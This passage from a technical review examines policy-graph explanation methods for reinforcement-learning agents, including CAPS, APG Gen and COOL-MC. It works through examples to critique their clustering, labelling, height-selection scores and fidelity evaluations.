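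With the action added, CLTree groups steps, whereas Topin and Veloso's function l(s) assigns each state to exactly one node. If a stochastic agent accelerates left from a state once and right from the same state another time, the two steps can end up in different nodes. The tree doesn't always separate actions, since the node for the bottom of the valley in the published Mountain Car graph contains several. Still, to place a new state in the tree, a user may also need the agent's action and value estimate.

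Bewley and Lawry use a decision tree called TripleTree to divide the state space itself into regions where the agent's action, its value estimates and the way the state changes over time are all similar. A state's position determines its region, so the tree suits someone who wants to look up what the agent will do next.

### Moving up and down the tree

The four-item agent from the earlier sections has four abstract states: A (it has neither ingredient), B (only item 4), C (only item 3) and D (both). The sample again has one step from each of the eight unfinished states. Suppose the cluster tree first separates D by its higher value, then B by whether the agent holds item 4, and finally A from C by whether it holds item 3. If the root alone counts as height 0, the tree gives four graphs, at heights 0 to 3.

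| Height | Nodes for the unfinished task | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ABCD | The agent makes items 4, 3 and 1 |
| 1 | ABC, D | It makes items 4 and 3 until it has both, then item 1 |
| 2 | AC, B, D | After item 4, it makes either item 3 or item 1 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | It makes items 4, 3, 4 and 1 in that order |

Each node at one height either stays as it is or divides in two at the next. Moving up the tree, CAPS merges the recorded steps of the two nodes and recounts where they lead. If nodes c₁ and c₂ contain n₁ and n₂ steps, the merged node leads to another node z with probability

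P(merged → z) = (n₁ · P(c₁ → z) + n₂ · P(c₂ → z)) / (n₁ + n₂)

Arrows between c₁ and c₂ become arrows from the merged node to itself. In the example, A always leads to B, and C always leads to D. When A and C merge at height 2, the new node leads to B half of the time and to D the other half. The result is the same three-node graph that APG Gen produces at ε = 1, including the misleading loop.

Height 1 has fewer nodes than height 2 but is arguably the better short summary. It hides the order in which the agent makes the ingredients but shows clearly that the agent prepares first and assembles afterwards. Height 2 adds detail but also suggests a choice that the agent never faces. A supervisor who only wants the overall plan could stop at height 1, while someone looking for loops would need height 3.

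McCalmon and colleagues publish a pair of graphs from consecutive levels of a tree, at heights 4 and 5. Each node splits into at most two, so going down one level can at most double the number of nodes. The finer graph has more specific groups and arrows that average over fewer steps, but it also has more nodes and arrows to follow. Neither graph has labels, so a reader can see how the structure changes but not which situations the extra nodes distinguish.

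They say that CLTree gives the user more direct control over the graph's size than k-means does, but this is a weak argument for the tree because k-means already lets a user set the exact number of clusters. A stronger argument is that the tree's levels are nested. K-means run with five clusters may draw different boundaries from k-means run with four, and the reader would then have to learn a new graph each time.

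Each cut applies a single height to the whole tree. If an agent's behaviour is complicated during landing and simple during the approach, a cut deep enough to show the landing in detail can split the approach into unnecessary nodes. A user could expand only the landing branch, but CAPS's automatic rule doesn't evaluate graphs that mix levels of detail.

### Actions on the arrows

CAPS labels each arrow with an action because the agent can take different actions from the same node. Suppose a node contains 20 steps. In 12 of them, the agent accelerates left and reaches node X. In the other 8, it doesn't accelerate, and it reaches X three times and node Y five times. The node therefore gets three arrows, one to X for accelerating left and two for not accelerating, to X and Y.

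| Action | Leads to | Share of the node's steps |
|---|---|---|
| accelerate left | X | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| don't accelerate | X | 3/20 = 0.15 |
| don't accelerate | Y | 5/20 = 0.25 |

The shares add up to 1. A reader can add the last two to find that the agent doesn't accelerate in 40% of the steps, or the first two to find that the node leads to X in 75%.

The CAPS papers are less clear about what the number on an arrow means. The printed formula for the transition probability counts only where the steps lead, regardless of the action. Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues describe the numbers as the probabilities of the different actions within a node. In the example above, accelerating left to X would have a probability of 0.75 under the formula and 0.60 under the other description. A graph should be labelled with the kind of probability it shows, because readers need to know this to multiply the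 numbers along a route.

A node's arrows may show several actions either because the agent chooses at random or because the node groups states in which the agent reliably takes different actions. For example, the published Blackjack graph has two nodes in which the player has less than 19 and the dealer shows a strong card. The agent usually sticks there, but sometimes takes another card. A reader can't tell from the arrows alone whether the agent is choosing at random or drawing on lower totals and sticking on higher ones.

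The recorded policy entropy could help to show whether a node mixes states where the agent behaves differently. If an agent chooses left or right with equal probability in every state of a node, the policy entropy is 1 bit in each state, and the entropy of the node's combined actions is also 1 bit. If it always goes left in half of the states and always right in the other half, the combined entropy is still 1 bit, but the policy entropy is 0 in every state. A large gap between the two figures means that the node mixes different behaviours and that going further down the tree may help. With a deterministic policy, only mixing can raise the combined entropy above 0.

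Labelling arrows with actions works only if there are few possible actions. Liu and colleagues found tasks with continuous actions harder to explain, because an action such as a steering angle could take a different value at every step, and each value would need its own arrow. They suggest dividing the actions into ranges by hand in small environments, but warn that this can lose a significant amount of information.

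### How CAPS chooses a height

A user who doesn't want to try different heights can let CAPS choose. It picks the height l that gives the smallest total of three terms:

ζ(l) + mean entropy of the cluster policy + α · |C(l)|

C(l) is the set of nodes at height l, and |C(l)| is their number. The weight α sets the penalty for each extra node.

A node's cluster policy is the share of its steps in which the agent takes each action. In the 20-step example above, it is 60% for accelerating left and 40% for not accelerating. CAPS computes the entropy of these shares for each node and averages the results. If the average is low, a reader can usually tell from the node what the agent will do.

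The value score ζ is meant to measure how well the arrows represent the way the agent moves through the environment. For each node c, CAPS averages the agent's own value estimates over the node's steps and calls the result V_gt(c), the "ground truth". It then estimates the same value from the nodes that c leads to:

V_est(c) = γ · Σ P(c → cᵢ) · V_gt(cᵢ)

ζ(l) is the average over all nodes of the squared difference between V_gt and V_est. McCalmon and colleagues based it on a measure that Zahavy and colleagues used to evaluate their own clusters.

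Both averages count every node equally, so a node with one recorded step affects the result as much as a node with 200. Suppose one node has a single action, with entropy 0, and another has two equally common actions, with entropy 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits. If the tree splits the second node on something irrelevant to the action, both halves still have an entropy of 1 bit, and the average rises to 0.67 bits even though the graph describes the actions as well as before. Weighting each node by its number of steps would avoid this.

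### The value score leaves out the reward

The value of a state equals the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The printed formula for V_est omits the expected reward. Even in a perfectly accurate graph, V_gt and V_est therefore differ by the expected reward of each step, and the score counts that difference as an error.

For example, the four-item agent earns −1 for every step except the last, and γ is 1. In the exact chain of four nodes, A has the value −3 and leads to B, which has the value −2, so V_est(A) is −2, an error of 1. B and C have the same error, while D leads straight to the finished task and has no error. The mean squared error is 3/4.

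In the three-node graph from height 2, the merged node AC has an average value of −2. It leads to B (value −2) half of the time and to D (value 0) the other half, so its estimate is −1, which is again off by 1. B always leads to AC, so its estimate is −2. This happens to be right because the merged node makes the future after B look one step longer than it is, and the missing reward cancels that error. D has no error either, so the average error across the three nodes is 1/3.

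Adding the reward to V_est corrects the score for the exact chain. The next table gives the results for all four heights. The averages exclude the terminal node, and the entropy uses natural logarithms.

| Height | Nodes | Printed value score | Value score with reward | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

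The printed score gets worse with every added node and is worst for the only graph that describes the agent exactly. The full rule never selects this exact chain, even with α = 0, which removes the penalty for size. It selects the three-node graph at α = 0, the two-node graph between α = 0.21 and α = 0.64, and the single node above that.

With the reward included, the rule picks the exact chain for any α below 0.19, then the two-node graph up to 0.81. It never picks the three-node graph. The corrected score still doesn't improve steadily with size, since it is worse for three nodes than for two. McCalmon and colleagues motivate their rule with the idea that errors fall as a graph grows, but a finer grouping can have larger errors if it splits the states badly.

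How much omitting the reward matters depends on the task. In Blackjack the agent earns nothing until the game ends, so only the final step is affected. In Cliffworld, where an agent walks across a grid and loses 1 point per move, almost every node of an accurate graph would have an error of 1. Cartpole gives 1 point for each step the pole stays up. If an agent could balance the pole forever, with γ below 1, every state would have the value 1/(1 − γ), and the printed score would be 1 at every height, or 0 if the reward were included. Either way, the value score would not help choose between heights.

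To fix this, CAPS would only need to record the reward at each step and add each node's average reward to its estimate. The five recorded items listed in the papers don't include the reward. Released code can differ from the formula in its paper, so a user should check how the code computes V_est before relying on the height it selects.

### Three terms in different units

Even with the reward included, the rule adds quantities with different units. The value score is in squared units of reward, the entropy is in bits or nats, and the last term is a number of nodes multiplied by α. The result therefore depends on choices unrelated to the agent's behaviour.

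If each step of the four-item task gave a reward of −10 instead of −1, the best policy would stay the same. The value scores would be 100 times larger, but the entropies wouldn't change. The printed rule would then choose a single node for every α from 0 upwards. The corrected rule would instead keep the exact chain until α reached about 2.9, up from 0.19.

Using bits for the entropy has a smaller effect. The printed rule then changes from three nodes to two at α = 0.35 instead of α = 0.21.

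A user could divide the value score by the variance of the recorded state values to remove the effect of the reward scale. The user would still have to decide how much accuracy an extra node is worth, and neither CAPS paper gives the α used for its published graphs. It may be easier to set a limit on the number of nodes a reader can handle and choose the most accurate height within it. The user would understand that limit more easily than an α of 0.2.

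### How the scores change with graph size

McCalmon and colleagues plotted the scores against the number of nodes. Both the value score and the mean entropy fell as the graph grew. They conclude that larger graphs represent the environment's transitions better, and they consider the fall in entropy natural because CAPS clusters partly by action. They take the best size to be an "inflection point" on the plot of the combined score, beyond which the gain in accuracy no longer justifies the extra nodes. The formula selects the lowest total, which isn't the same as a mathematical inflection point, where a curve changes the direction it bends.

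The falling value score and the four-item result can both be correct, though they seem to conflict. Suppose a coarse node mixes a state worth −99 with one worth −1, averaging −50. A state worth −2 that leads into this node would get an estimate of −50, an error of 48. Splitting the node reduces the error to 1, which is the missing reward. If a tree's upper levels contain many such mixtures, the printed score will fall as the graph grows, so we can't tell from the plots whether the program that produced them included the reward.

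Part of the fall in entropy may also come from the small sample. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, so that the true entropy is 1 bit. In a node with two recorded steps, the measured entropy is 0 if the actions match and 1 bit if they differ. Each happens half of the time, so the average is 0.5 bits. In a node with one step, the measured entropy is always 0. With fewer than 500 steps to divide, a deep tree soon reaches nodes this small, and the agent appears more predictable than it is.

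A new recording of the same agent would show whether the finer graphs only fit chance patterns in the original sample. A user could keep the nodes and their action shares from that sample, place the new steps in the tree, and check how well the old shares predict the new actions at each height. If the finer graphs only fit chance patterns, predictions would stop improving or get worse as the graphs get finer.

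## How do the groups get descriptions in words?

CAPS clusters states into groups, then describes each group using predicates, which are yes-or-no statements that a user writes in advance, such as "the car is moving left slowly". It checks which predicates are true in each state of a group and turns the results into one short label. This is difficult because the states in a group rarely all satisfy the same predicates.

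### A robot that answers questions

McCalmon and colleagues adapted their labelling from a system for robots. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) present algorithms that let a robot describe its policy to the people who work with it. They point out that a co-worker may learn little about a robot's behaviour from reading its control code, particularly if statistical methods produced the policy. Their system answers general and targeted questions. They demonstrated it on several kinds of controller, including conditional rules and deep reinforcement learning, and report that it helps non-experts diagnose faults.

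Suppose someone asks when the four-item agent from the earlier sections makes item 4. A program collects the unfinished states in which the agent does so, then looks for the shortest combination of predicates that is true in those states and false in the other unfinished ones. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying logical expressions, finds this combination by merging terms.

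The agent makes item 4 in states 000, 100, 010 and 110, where the three digits are those for items 2, 3 and 4. States 000 and 100 differ only in item 2, so the algorithm merges them into –00, where the dash means that the item doesn't matter. It merges 010 and 110 into –10 in the same way. These two results differ only in item 3, so it merges them into ––0, which gives the answer "when it does not hold item 4".

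To describe when the agent makes item 1, the algorithm merges 011 and 111 into –11, which means "when it holds items 3 and 4". APG Gen listed no features for this node, so the minimisation adds a condition that was missing from the node's description. If several merged terms remain, the algorithm picks the smallest set that covers all the states and joins the terms with "or".

### The cost of the shortest description

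The work can grow exponentially with the number of predicates. With n predicates, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. For each predicate, a merged term can require it to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so there are 3ⁿ possible terms.

| Predicates | Combinations of true and false | Possible terms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 27 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 3.5 billion |

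Liu and colleagues say they left the algorithm out of CAPS because of this growth in memory and running time. That is a good reason if the vocabulary is large, but their Mountain Car vocabulary has only ten predicates, and a computer can easily handle 1,024 combinations.

### One contrary state

Disagreement between states is a more serious problem for small vocabularies. According to McCalmon and colleagues, Hayes and Shah's method includes a predicate only if it is true in every state of the group. They found that the method often fails to identify anything the states have in common, especially as the data grows, and they suspect that a single contrary state is enough to rule out a predicate.

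Suppose a predicate is true in 99% of the situations that a group covers, and the recorded steps are independent. The predicate then has a 90% chance of being true in every step if 10 are recorded, but only a 37% chance if 100 are. Recording more of the same behaviour therefore makes a label less likely.

Boolean minimisation can avoid this failure by using "or". If 99 states are high on the left slope and one is at the bottom, it would return a longer description that includes the exception. An exact description is impossible only when a state outside the group satisfies exactly the same predicates as one inside. The published example labels from Hayes and Shah's method contain "and" and "not" but never "or", which suggests that McCalmon and colleagues compared CAPS with the stricter rule, under which all the states must agree.

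### How CAPS builds a label

CAPS tolerates some disagreement. It builds each label as follows:

1. The user writes the predicates and sorts them into exclusive groups, in which no two predicates can be true in the same state.
2. CAPS checks every predicate in every recorded state and stores the answers as a list of ones and zeros.
3. For each node, it keeps the predicates that are true in more than a share β of the node's states.
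4. It joins two kept predicates with "or" if they belong to the same exclusive group.
5. It joins any other pair with "and" if their correlation exceeds a threshold δ, and with "or" if it does not.

Mountain Car has two exclusive groups of five predicates each. The position predicates, from left to right, are high up on the left slope, on the left slope, at the bottom, on the right slope, and high up on the right slope. The velocity predicates are moving left quickly, moving left slowly, not moving, moving right slowly, and moving right quickly. In this order, a car high up on the left slope and moving left slowly has the list 10000 01000.

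To add a new environment to the code from McCalmon and colleagues, a user writes the predicates as a Python class and has to decide at what speed "slowly" becomes "quickly". These decisions affect only the labels, because CAPS has already formed the nodes and arrows. A user can therefore reword a predicate without clustering the states again.

McCalmon and colleagues' claim that the threshold β guarantees at least some relevant description is true only if β is low enough. With β = 0.5, a node whose states are spread evenly over the five positions has no position in its label, because each position covers only 20% of the states. If one of the five positions always applies, any β below 0.2 guarantees that the label includes at least one of them. But a low β can also result in several positions in the same label.

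### Ten states from Mountain Car

Suppose a node contains ten states from the part of an episode in which the car climbs the left slope, stops and starts to roll back.

| States | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | high up on the left slope | moving left slowly |
| 7 | high up on the left slope | not moving |
| 8–10 | on the left slope | moving right slowly |

With β = 0.5, CAPS keeps "high up on the left slope", which is true in 70% of the states, and "moving left slowly", which is true in 60%. No other predicate passes. The two belong to different exclusive groups, so CAPS computes their correlation. For yes-or-no predicates, the formula is

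ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of states in which each predicate is true, and p₁₂ is the share in which both are. Here ρ = (0.6 − 0.7 · 0.6) / √(0.21 · 0.24), or about 0.80.

With δ = 0.5, the label is "high up on the left slope and moving left slowly", which is true of only six of the ten states. In three of the others, the car is lower down and moving the opposite way. A rule that required the label to be true of every state would give no label, because neither the position nor the velocity is the same in all ten.

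The CAPS label is more useful than a blank node, but a reader can't tell that it has four exceptions. Next to the label, CAPS could print the share of states in which the whole label is true, which is 60% here. It already has the lists of ones and zeros needed to calculate this share.

A label can also be true of states in other nodes. CAPS labels each node separately, so two nodes can get the same label. An exact minimisation avoids this by also requiring the label to be false for states outside the node.

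### Correlation is not the same as being true together

The correlation measures whether two predicates tend to change together, but "and" is appropriate if they are usually true together, and these two criteria can lead to opposite choices. Suppose that in another group of ten states, "high up on the left slope" is false only in state 1, and "moving left slowly" is false only in state 2. Both are true in eight states, but their correlation is about −0.11, so CAPS would join them with "or". In the earlier example, CAPS used "and" although both predicates were true in only six states.

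If a predicate is true in every state of the node, its standard deviation is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and the correlation is undefined. This can easily happen in a good cluster, where many states share a position or a velocity. Such a predicate should be the most reliable part of the label, but neither CAPS paper has a rule for joining it to the other predicates.

The outcome then depends on the code. Common Python libraries return "not a number" for such a correlation, and testing whether this exceeds δ gives false, so a direct translation of the published procedure would choose "or". If the car is high up on the left slope in all ten states and moving left slowly in nine, the label would be "high up on the left slope or moving left slowly". This is true of all ten states, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the car is sometimes elsewhere. Before relying on the labels,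 a user should test the code on a group in which one predicate is always true.

Replacing the correlation with p₁₂ would solve both problems. CAPS would use "and" if both predicates were true in more than, say, 75% of the node's states. An always-true predicate would then cause no trouble, because p₁₂ would equal the share of states in which the other predicate is true.

### A longer label can have several readings

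CAPS chooses a connective for each pair of predicates, but a label with more than two predicates also needs brackets or another way to show which parts belong together. This problem arises in the first ten-state example with β lowered to 0.25, because CAPS then also keeps "on the left slope" and "moving right slowly", each true in 30% of the states. The four predicates form six pairs.

| Pair | Correlation | Connective |
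|---|---|---|
| high up on the left slope, on the left slope | not needed | or |
| moving left slowly, moving right slowly | not needed | or |
| high up on the left slope, moving left slowly | 0.80 | and |
| on the left slope, moving right slowly | 1 | and |
| high up on the left slope, moving right slowly | −1 | or |
| on the left slope, moving left slowly | −0.80 | or |

One way to combine these is "either high up on the left slope and moving left slowly, or on the left slope and moving right slowly". This is true of nine of the ten states and describes how the car slowed near the top and then rolled back. Another way is "either high up on the left slope or on the left slope, and moving either left slowly or right slowly". This is true of the same nine states, but it also covers a car that is still climbing the lower slope. No state in the node matches that situation, so a supervisor could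 wrongly expect the node's actions there.

The published pseudocode adds a phrase for each pair but doesn't specify how to combine the phrases into one sentence. McCalmon and colleagues say that their labels include only combinations of predicates that occurred in the data. Labels written under the second reading don't meet that standard, but the published Cartpole labels have the same form as those labels.

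A user could get a single reading by counting whole combinations instead of separate predicates. In the example, one combination covers six states, another covers three, and the third covers one. If CAPS dropped any combination below 20% and minimised the rest, it would produce the first reading, including its brackets. This would take little extra work for Mountain Car, where each state has one position and one velocity, so at most 25 combinations can occur.

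Another option is to print each cluster's ranges of position and velocity from the cluster tree. These ranges include every recorded state in the cluster, so the label would have no exceptions, but a reader would have to work out where on the hill each position lies. Numbers are easier to use in Blackjack, where McCalmon and colleagues describe one node by a player's total between 0 and 16.

### The Cartpole labels

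McCalmon and colleagues compare the two methods on three nodes from Cartpole, the pole-balancing task. The table gives the labels in shortened form.

| Node | CAPS | Hayes and Shah's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pole standing up, and cart moving left or right, and cart on the left or in the middle | no label |
| 2 | pole stabilising to the right or standing up, and cart moving right, and cart in the middle | pole not falling left, and cart moving right, and cart in the middle |
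| 3 | pole stabilising to the left or standing up, and cart moving left, and cart in the middle | cart moving left |

CAPS labels all three nodes and always describes the pole, which the agent has to balance. The stricter method labels node 3 only as "cart moving left", leaving out the pole and the cart's position. That label could apply to many quite different situations, so node 3 is the best evidence for tolerating exceptions.

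However, the shorter labels are more reliable. If the stricter method keeps every predicate on which all the states agree, its label for node 3 implies that the cart was outside the middle in at least one recorded state, and the CAPS label is false in that state. In node 2, the two methods agree about the cart, and the stricter one adds that the pole is never falling left. CAPS can't express this because it never uses negated predicates.

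The CAPS label for node 1 is long but doesn't rule out much. If the only other position is "on the right", the label just means "the pole is upright and the cart is not on the right". The three nodes are only examples, and neither CAPS paper reports how often each method leaves a node unlabelled or in what share of states its labels are true.

The papers don't give the values of β and δ either, but β must be below 0.5. CAPS kept both the predicate for moving left and the one for moving right in node 1's label. The cart can't move both ways in the same state, so the two predicates can't each be true in more than half of the node's states.

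The same label is hard to derive from the rule for δ. Suppose the cart is always moving either left or right. The correlations of "standing up" with the two directions then have the same size but opposite signs, so they can't both exceed δ if δ is at least 0. If the pole is standing up in every state, both correlations are undefined. Yet the label has "and" between "standing up" and the pair of directions. CAPS may in practice join the predicates within each exclusive group with "or" and then join the groups with "and". In that case, δ would have no effect on these labels, and the word "and" would not be evidence that the predicates it connects occur together.

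## How closely do the graphs match the agents?

A graph with clear labels can still describe the agent wrongly. Topin and Veloso tested APG Gen on agents whose best behaviour they could compute exactly. McCalmon and colleagues compared the actions in CAPS graphs with those of trained neural networks. Some researchers let a second agent act from a graph, and others skipped the grouping and analysed every state an agent can reach.

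### Three tests on generated tasks

Topin and Veloso ran all their tests in PrereqWorld, the item-making task. They generated tasks at random, with ingredient rules chosen so that the agent needed an average of about two steps per item to finish. Each point on their plots covers 100 tasks. For the tests of features and forecasts, they checked 1,000 states or trajectories in each task.

In a test of feature importance, APG Gen sorted the fifteen features of a state into important and unimportant ones. It sorted over 93% of the features correctly when given recorded steps from 10% of the unfinished states. With steps from 80% of those states, it sorted 98.7% correctly in both deterministic and stochastic tasks.

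These percentages are per feature. With fifteen features per state, 93% means about one mistake per state on average, and 98.7% means about one in every five states. The paper doesn't report how many features are actually important. If only three of the fifteen mattered in a typical state, a program that called every feature unimportant would be right 80% of the time.

Topin and Veloso compared APG Gen's answers with a "ground truth" for each task but don't explain how they computed it. If the ground truth came from feature lists for the complete set of states, the test would show that a small sample gives nearly the same lists as a full one, but not that the agent ignores features missing from the lists. For the four-item agent, item 4 is missing from the feature list for state 0000, yet adding item 4 changes the agent's action.

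In a test of forecasting, APG Gen predicted the probabilities of the agent's actions several steps ahead, using a sample half the size of the set of unfinished states. Accuracy was measured by how often these predictions agreed with the true probabilities. The forecasts were consistently correct in deterministic tasks. In stochastic tasks, accuracy fell gradually as the number of steps increased, even when ingredients had only a small chance of remaining after use.

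Topin and Veloso measured graph size on tasks with 5 to 30 items, which have 32 to 1,073,741,824 states. Each new item doubles the number of states, but the number of nodes in the graph grew more slowly than the number of items. They take this as a sign that a graph's size depends more on the length of the task than on the number of states.

The graphs can't keep growing this slowly if they are to stay exact. In a deterministic task, two states that need different numbers of steps to finish have different futures, so they belong in different nodes. A thirty-item task takes at least 54 steps on average under the paper's rule for generating tasks, so an exact graph needs at least 55 nodes, including one for the finished task. That is tiny compared with a billion states, but a lot for a person to read.

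The samples in this test were also much larger than most users could collect. In a thirty-item task, a sample of half the unfinished states contains about 268 million states, each with its own recorded step.

All the policies and their exact state values came from value iteration, not from neural networks. The tests therefore show how well APG Gen groups states when its inputs are correct, but not how well it works when a network estimates the values with errors. The agents also behaved optimally, so we can't tell from the tests whether a graph would reveal a badly trained agent's faults.

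### How CAPS compares with the other methods

McCalmon and colleagues tested their graphs on neural-network agents. They trained some with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which gives a stochastic policy, and others as deep Q-networks (DQN), which give a deterministic one. They measured fidelity, the share of the agent's actions that match the action the graph gives for the same state. They simulated about 2,000 timesteps in each environment and averaged the results over ten graphs per method. The comparison with APG Gen and the method of Zahavy and colleagues used only PPO agents.

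McCalmon and colleagues say the fidelity of CAPS is better than or comparable to that of the other two methods, with one exception where APG Gen does better. They show the scores in a bar chart and give no percentages in the text. Liu and colleagues repeat this conclusion in the journal version, but with different environments and a different name for the exception.

| | Conference paper | Journal version |
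|---|---|---|
| Environments in both | Blackjack, Cliffworld, Mountain Car | Blackjack, Cliffworld, Mountain Car |
| Environments in one only | Cartpole, Lunar Lander | Gridworld, Taxi |
| Where APG Gen did better | "Gridworld" | Cliffworld |

The conference paper doesn't list Gridworld among its five environments, but its appendix describes Cliffworld as "a standard gridworld", so the two versions of the paper probably use different names for the same environment.

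In the exception, the graph matches the agent because APG Gen sorts the steps by action at the start. If the agent is deterministic, all the recorded steps match their nodes, even if the rest of the graph is wrong. Both versions instead say that the policy there is so close to deterministic that APG Gen can memorise which action goes with which state.

Testing on new steps is also difficult because the tester has to decide which node each step belongs to. An APG Gen node is defined partly by the agent's action. If the tester uses the policy's action to find the node, the node is certain to have the right action, and the test is circular. CAPS can have the same problem, since the action is one of the inputs to its cluster tree. Neither paper explains how the researchers placed the 2,000 steps. A fair test would place them using only the features of the state.

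Neither paper gives the thresholds for converting Mountain Car's position and velocity into the binary features that APG Gen needs. One threshold for each would give only four combinations, too few to describe the climb in any detail, while twenty for each would give 441, enough to separate most of the recorded situations. APG Gen's score in Mountain Car could therefore depend on the choice of thresholds as much as on the method. Liu and colleagues similarly attribute the lower fidelity of Zahavy and colleagues' method to its hand-made features.

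If an agent's policy is stochastic, even a perfect graph can't always match its actions. For example, if the agent goes left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time in some state, a perfect graph shows those same probabilities. Always choosing the graph's more common action matches the agent 60% of the time. Drawing an action at random from the graph's probabilities matches it only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Running the agent's own policy a second time in the same states would give a reference score that accounts for this randomness, but neither paper reports one.

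CAPS had similar fidelity for PPO and DQN agents. McCalmon and colleagues conclude that CAPS doesn't depend on the training algorithm. The result supports using CAPS with both stochastic and deterministic policies, though two algorithms are little evidence for a claim about all training algorithms.

### What matching actions can miss

A graph can score highly without containing much information if the agent takes one action most of the time. Suppose a lunar lander fires no engine in 90% of its steps. A graph with one node, labelled "do nothing", then has a fidelity of 90%, although it leaves out every decision to fire an engine. Calculating the score separately for each action would expose this. The graph would score 100% for doing nothing and 0% for each of the three engines, an average of 25%.

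Fidelity also doesn't depend on where the arrows lead, so it would stay the same even if every arrow led to the wrong node. The three-node graph of the four-item agent has a fidelity of 100%, because the agent makes item 4 in all four states of the merged node. But the graph gives only a 50% chance that the agent will make item 3 next from 0000, when it always does. This is a serious gap, because the arrows distinguish a policy graph from a list of rules.

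Rare situations barely affect the score. If a fault occurs in one step out of 1,000, a test of 2,000 steps will contain about two examples of it. A graph that gets both wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points.

Cliffworld is an extreme case because its moves are deterministic and the agent always starts in the same corner. An agent with a nearly deterministic policy repeats almost the same route in every episode, so 2,000 steps may cover only a handful of different states. High fidelity on those states is little evidence of what the agent would do elsewhere on the grid.

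### An agent that acts from the graph

Small mismatches in individual actions can add up. If the graph gives the wrong action just as the pole begins to fall, the pole may be beyond recovery a few steps later. A fidelity test doesn't show this, because the original agent stays in control and the tester only compares its choices with the graph's.

Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, used policy graphs to choose actions in Cartpole. They followed Hayes and Shah's approach, in which each node is a combination of true and false predicates. They trained 15 DQN agents for each of seven training lengths, from 10,000 to 70,000 steps, which gave 105 agents of varying skill. For each agent, they recorded 2,000 episodes of up to 200 steps and built a graph from them. They then built a second agent that looks up the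 current node in the graph and takes the action the original agent took most often there. If the node isn't in the graph, the second agent uses a similar node.

In their first version, Climent and colleagues used ten predicates, which covered the cart's position and direction and whether the pole was upright, falling or stabilising. The graph's explanations could seem sensible to a person, but the second agent dropped the pole or left the track in a high percentage of runs. The researchers concluded that the original agent had learned to keep the pole tilted but stable while the cart moved, which the predicates couldn't express. After they added two predicates for a pole "stuck" to the left or right, the second agent performed well.

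The printed definitions don't fully explain this improvement. They classify a tilted pole as falling if it is moving away from the centre and as stabilising if it is moving back. The new predicates apply only if neither is true, so the pole's velocity must be exactly zero. That would almost never happen with continuous measurements. The program may have allowed a small range around zero, but the paper doesn't mention one.

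With twelve predicates, Climent and colleagues compared five ways of choosing actions. They counted a run as a success if the pole stayed up for 200 steps.

| Who chooses the action | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 78.65% |
| Agent acting from the graph | 78.16% |
| Original or graph, at random for each step | 72.95% |
| Original or a random action, at random for each step | 5.54% |
| Random action | 0.00% |

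The mixed agents test whether the graph's actions work alongside the original agent's. Replacing half of the original agent's actions with random ones almost always led to failure, but replacing half with the graph's actions lowered the success rate by less than six percentage points. The graph therefore captures much of how the agent balances the pole.

The agents still differ considerably in ways the success rates don't show. The agent acting from the graph failed noticeably often between about steps 25 and 50. Climent and colleagues attribute this to situations in which the pole is far from the centre and the simplified states don't give enough detail. They also compared individual runs by starting all the agents from the same random situations. The correlation between the original agent and the graph agent was 0.55 for the pole's movement but only 0.26 for the cart's movement, which follows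 most directly from the agent's actions. They conclude that the graph gives a rough account of the general strategy but may not explain a particular run precisely.

The graph agent sometimes did better than the original. For agents trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, it succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the originals stayed below 80%. Climent and colleagues take this as evidence that the graph generalises well. But taking the most common action in each node can remove the original's occasional mistakes, so someone using the graph to look for an agent's faults may see a more reliable agent than the real one.

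This test is stricter than fidelity because a wrong action affects the states that follow. But it doesn't check the arrows either, because the graph only supplies an action and the simulator determines the next state. A researcher could test the arrows by starting at a node, following them at random many times, and comparing the resulting routes with those of real episodes. Topin and Veloso's forecasts are the closest to such a test, but they cover only PrereqWorld.

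### Checking every state the agent can reach

If the rules of the environment are known, a program can calculate the agent's behaviour exactly. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) does this for an agent that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool, COOL-MC, starts at the initial state, looks up the policy's action, and adds every state that could follow, with its probability. It then repeats this for each new state. The result is the Markov chain that the policy induces, with one node for each reachable state and no grouping.

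COOL-MC then passes the chain to a model checker called Storm, which calculates the probability of events described in a formal language, such as "the patient eventually survives". A user can also label states by their features, such as low blood pressure, and ask about the routes between them.

The same method could check an abstract policy graph. For example, a user could ask how likely the four-item agent is to make item 3 twice when it starts with nothing. The probability is 0 in the exact chain and 1/4 in the merged three-node graph, so the comparison would reveal the false loop that fidelity does not detect.

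Gross used a benchmark based on about 17,000 patient records. It has 716 clinical states, each described by 47 features, and an extra starting state. Its 25 actions combine five doses of intravenous fluids with five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Model checking gave a survival probability of 87.51% for the best possible policy and 63.3% for the worst. Gross then trained a PPO agent, first by imitating the best policy and then by reinforcement learning with a safeguard that replaced any suboptimal action. The trained agent also reached 87.51%.

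The chain also shows that about 21.6% of patients survive without the agent ever recommending treatment. The agent recommends the highest dose of both treatments in only 2.8% of the states, but 10.3% of patients reach one of those states. Counting states would therefore understate how often patients receive the most aggressive treatment. These figures have no sampling error, so even a very rare event would appear with its correct probability in the model.

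COOL-MC also measures which features the policy uses, in two ways. Pruning disconnects one feature from the network, rebuilds the chain and calculates how much the survival probability changes. Permutation shuffles one feature's values across the states and checks how often the policy changes its action. Both methods rerun the policy with altered inputs, so unlike FIRM, they always score a feature as zero if the network ignores it.

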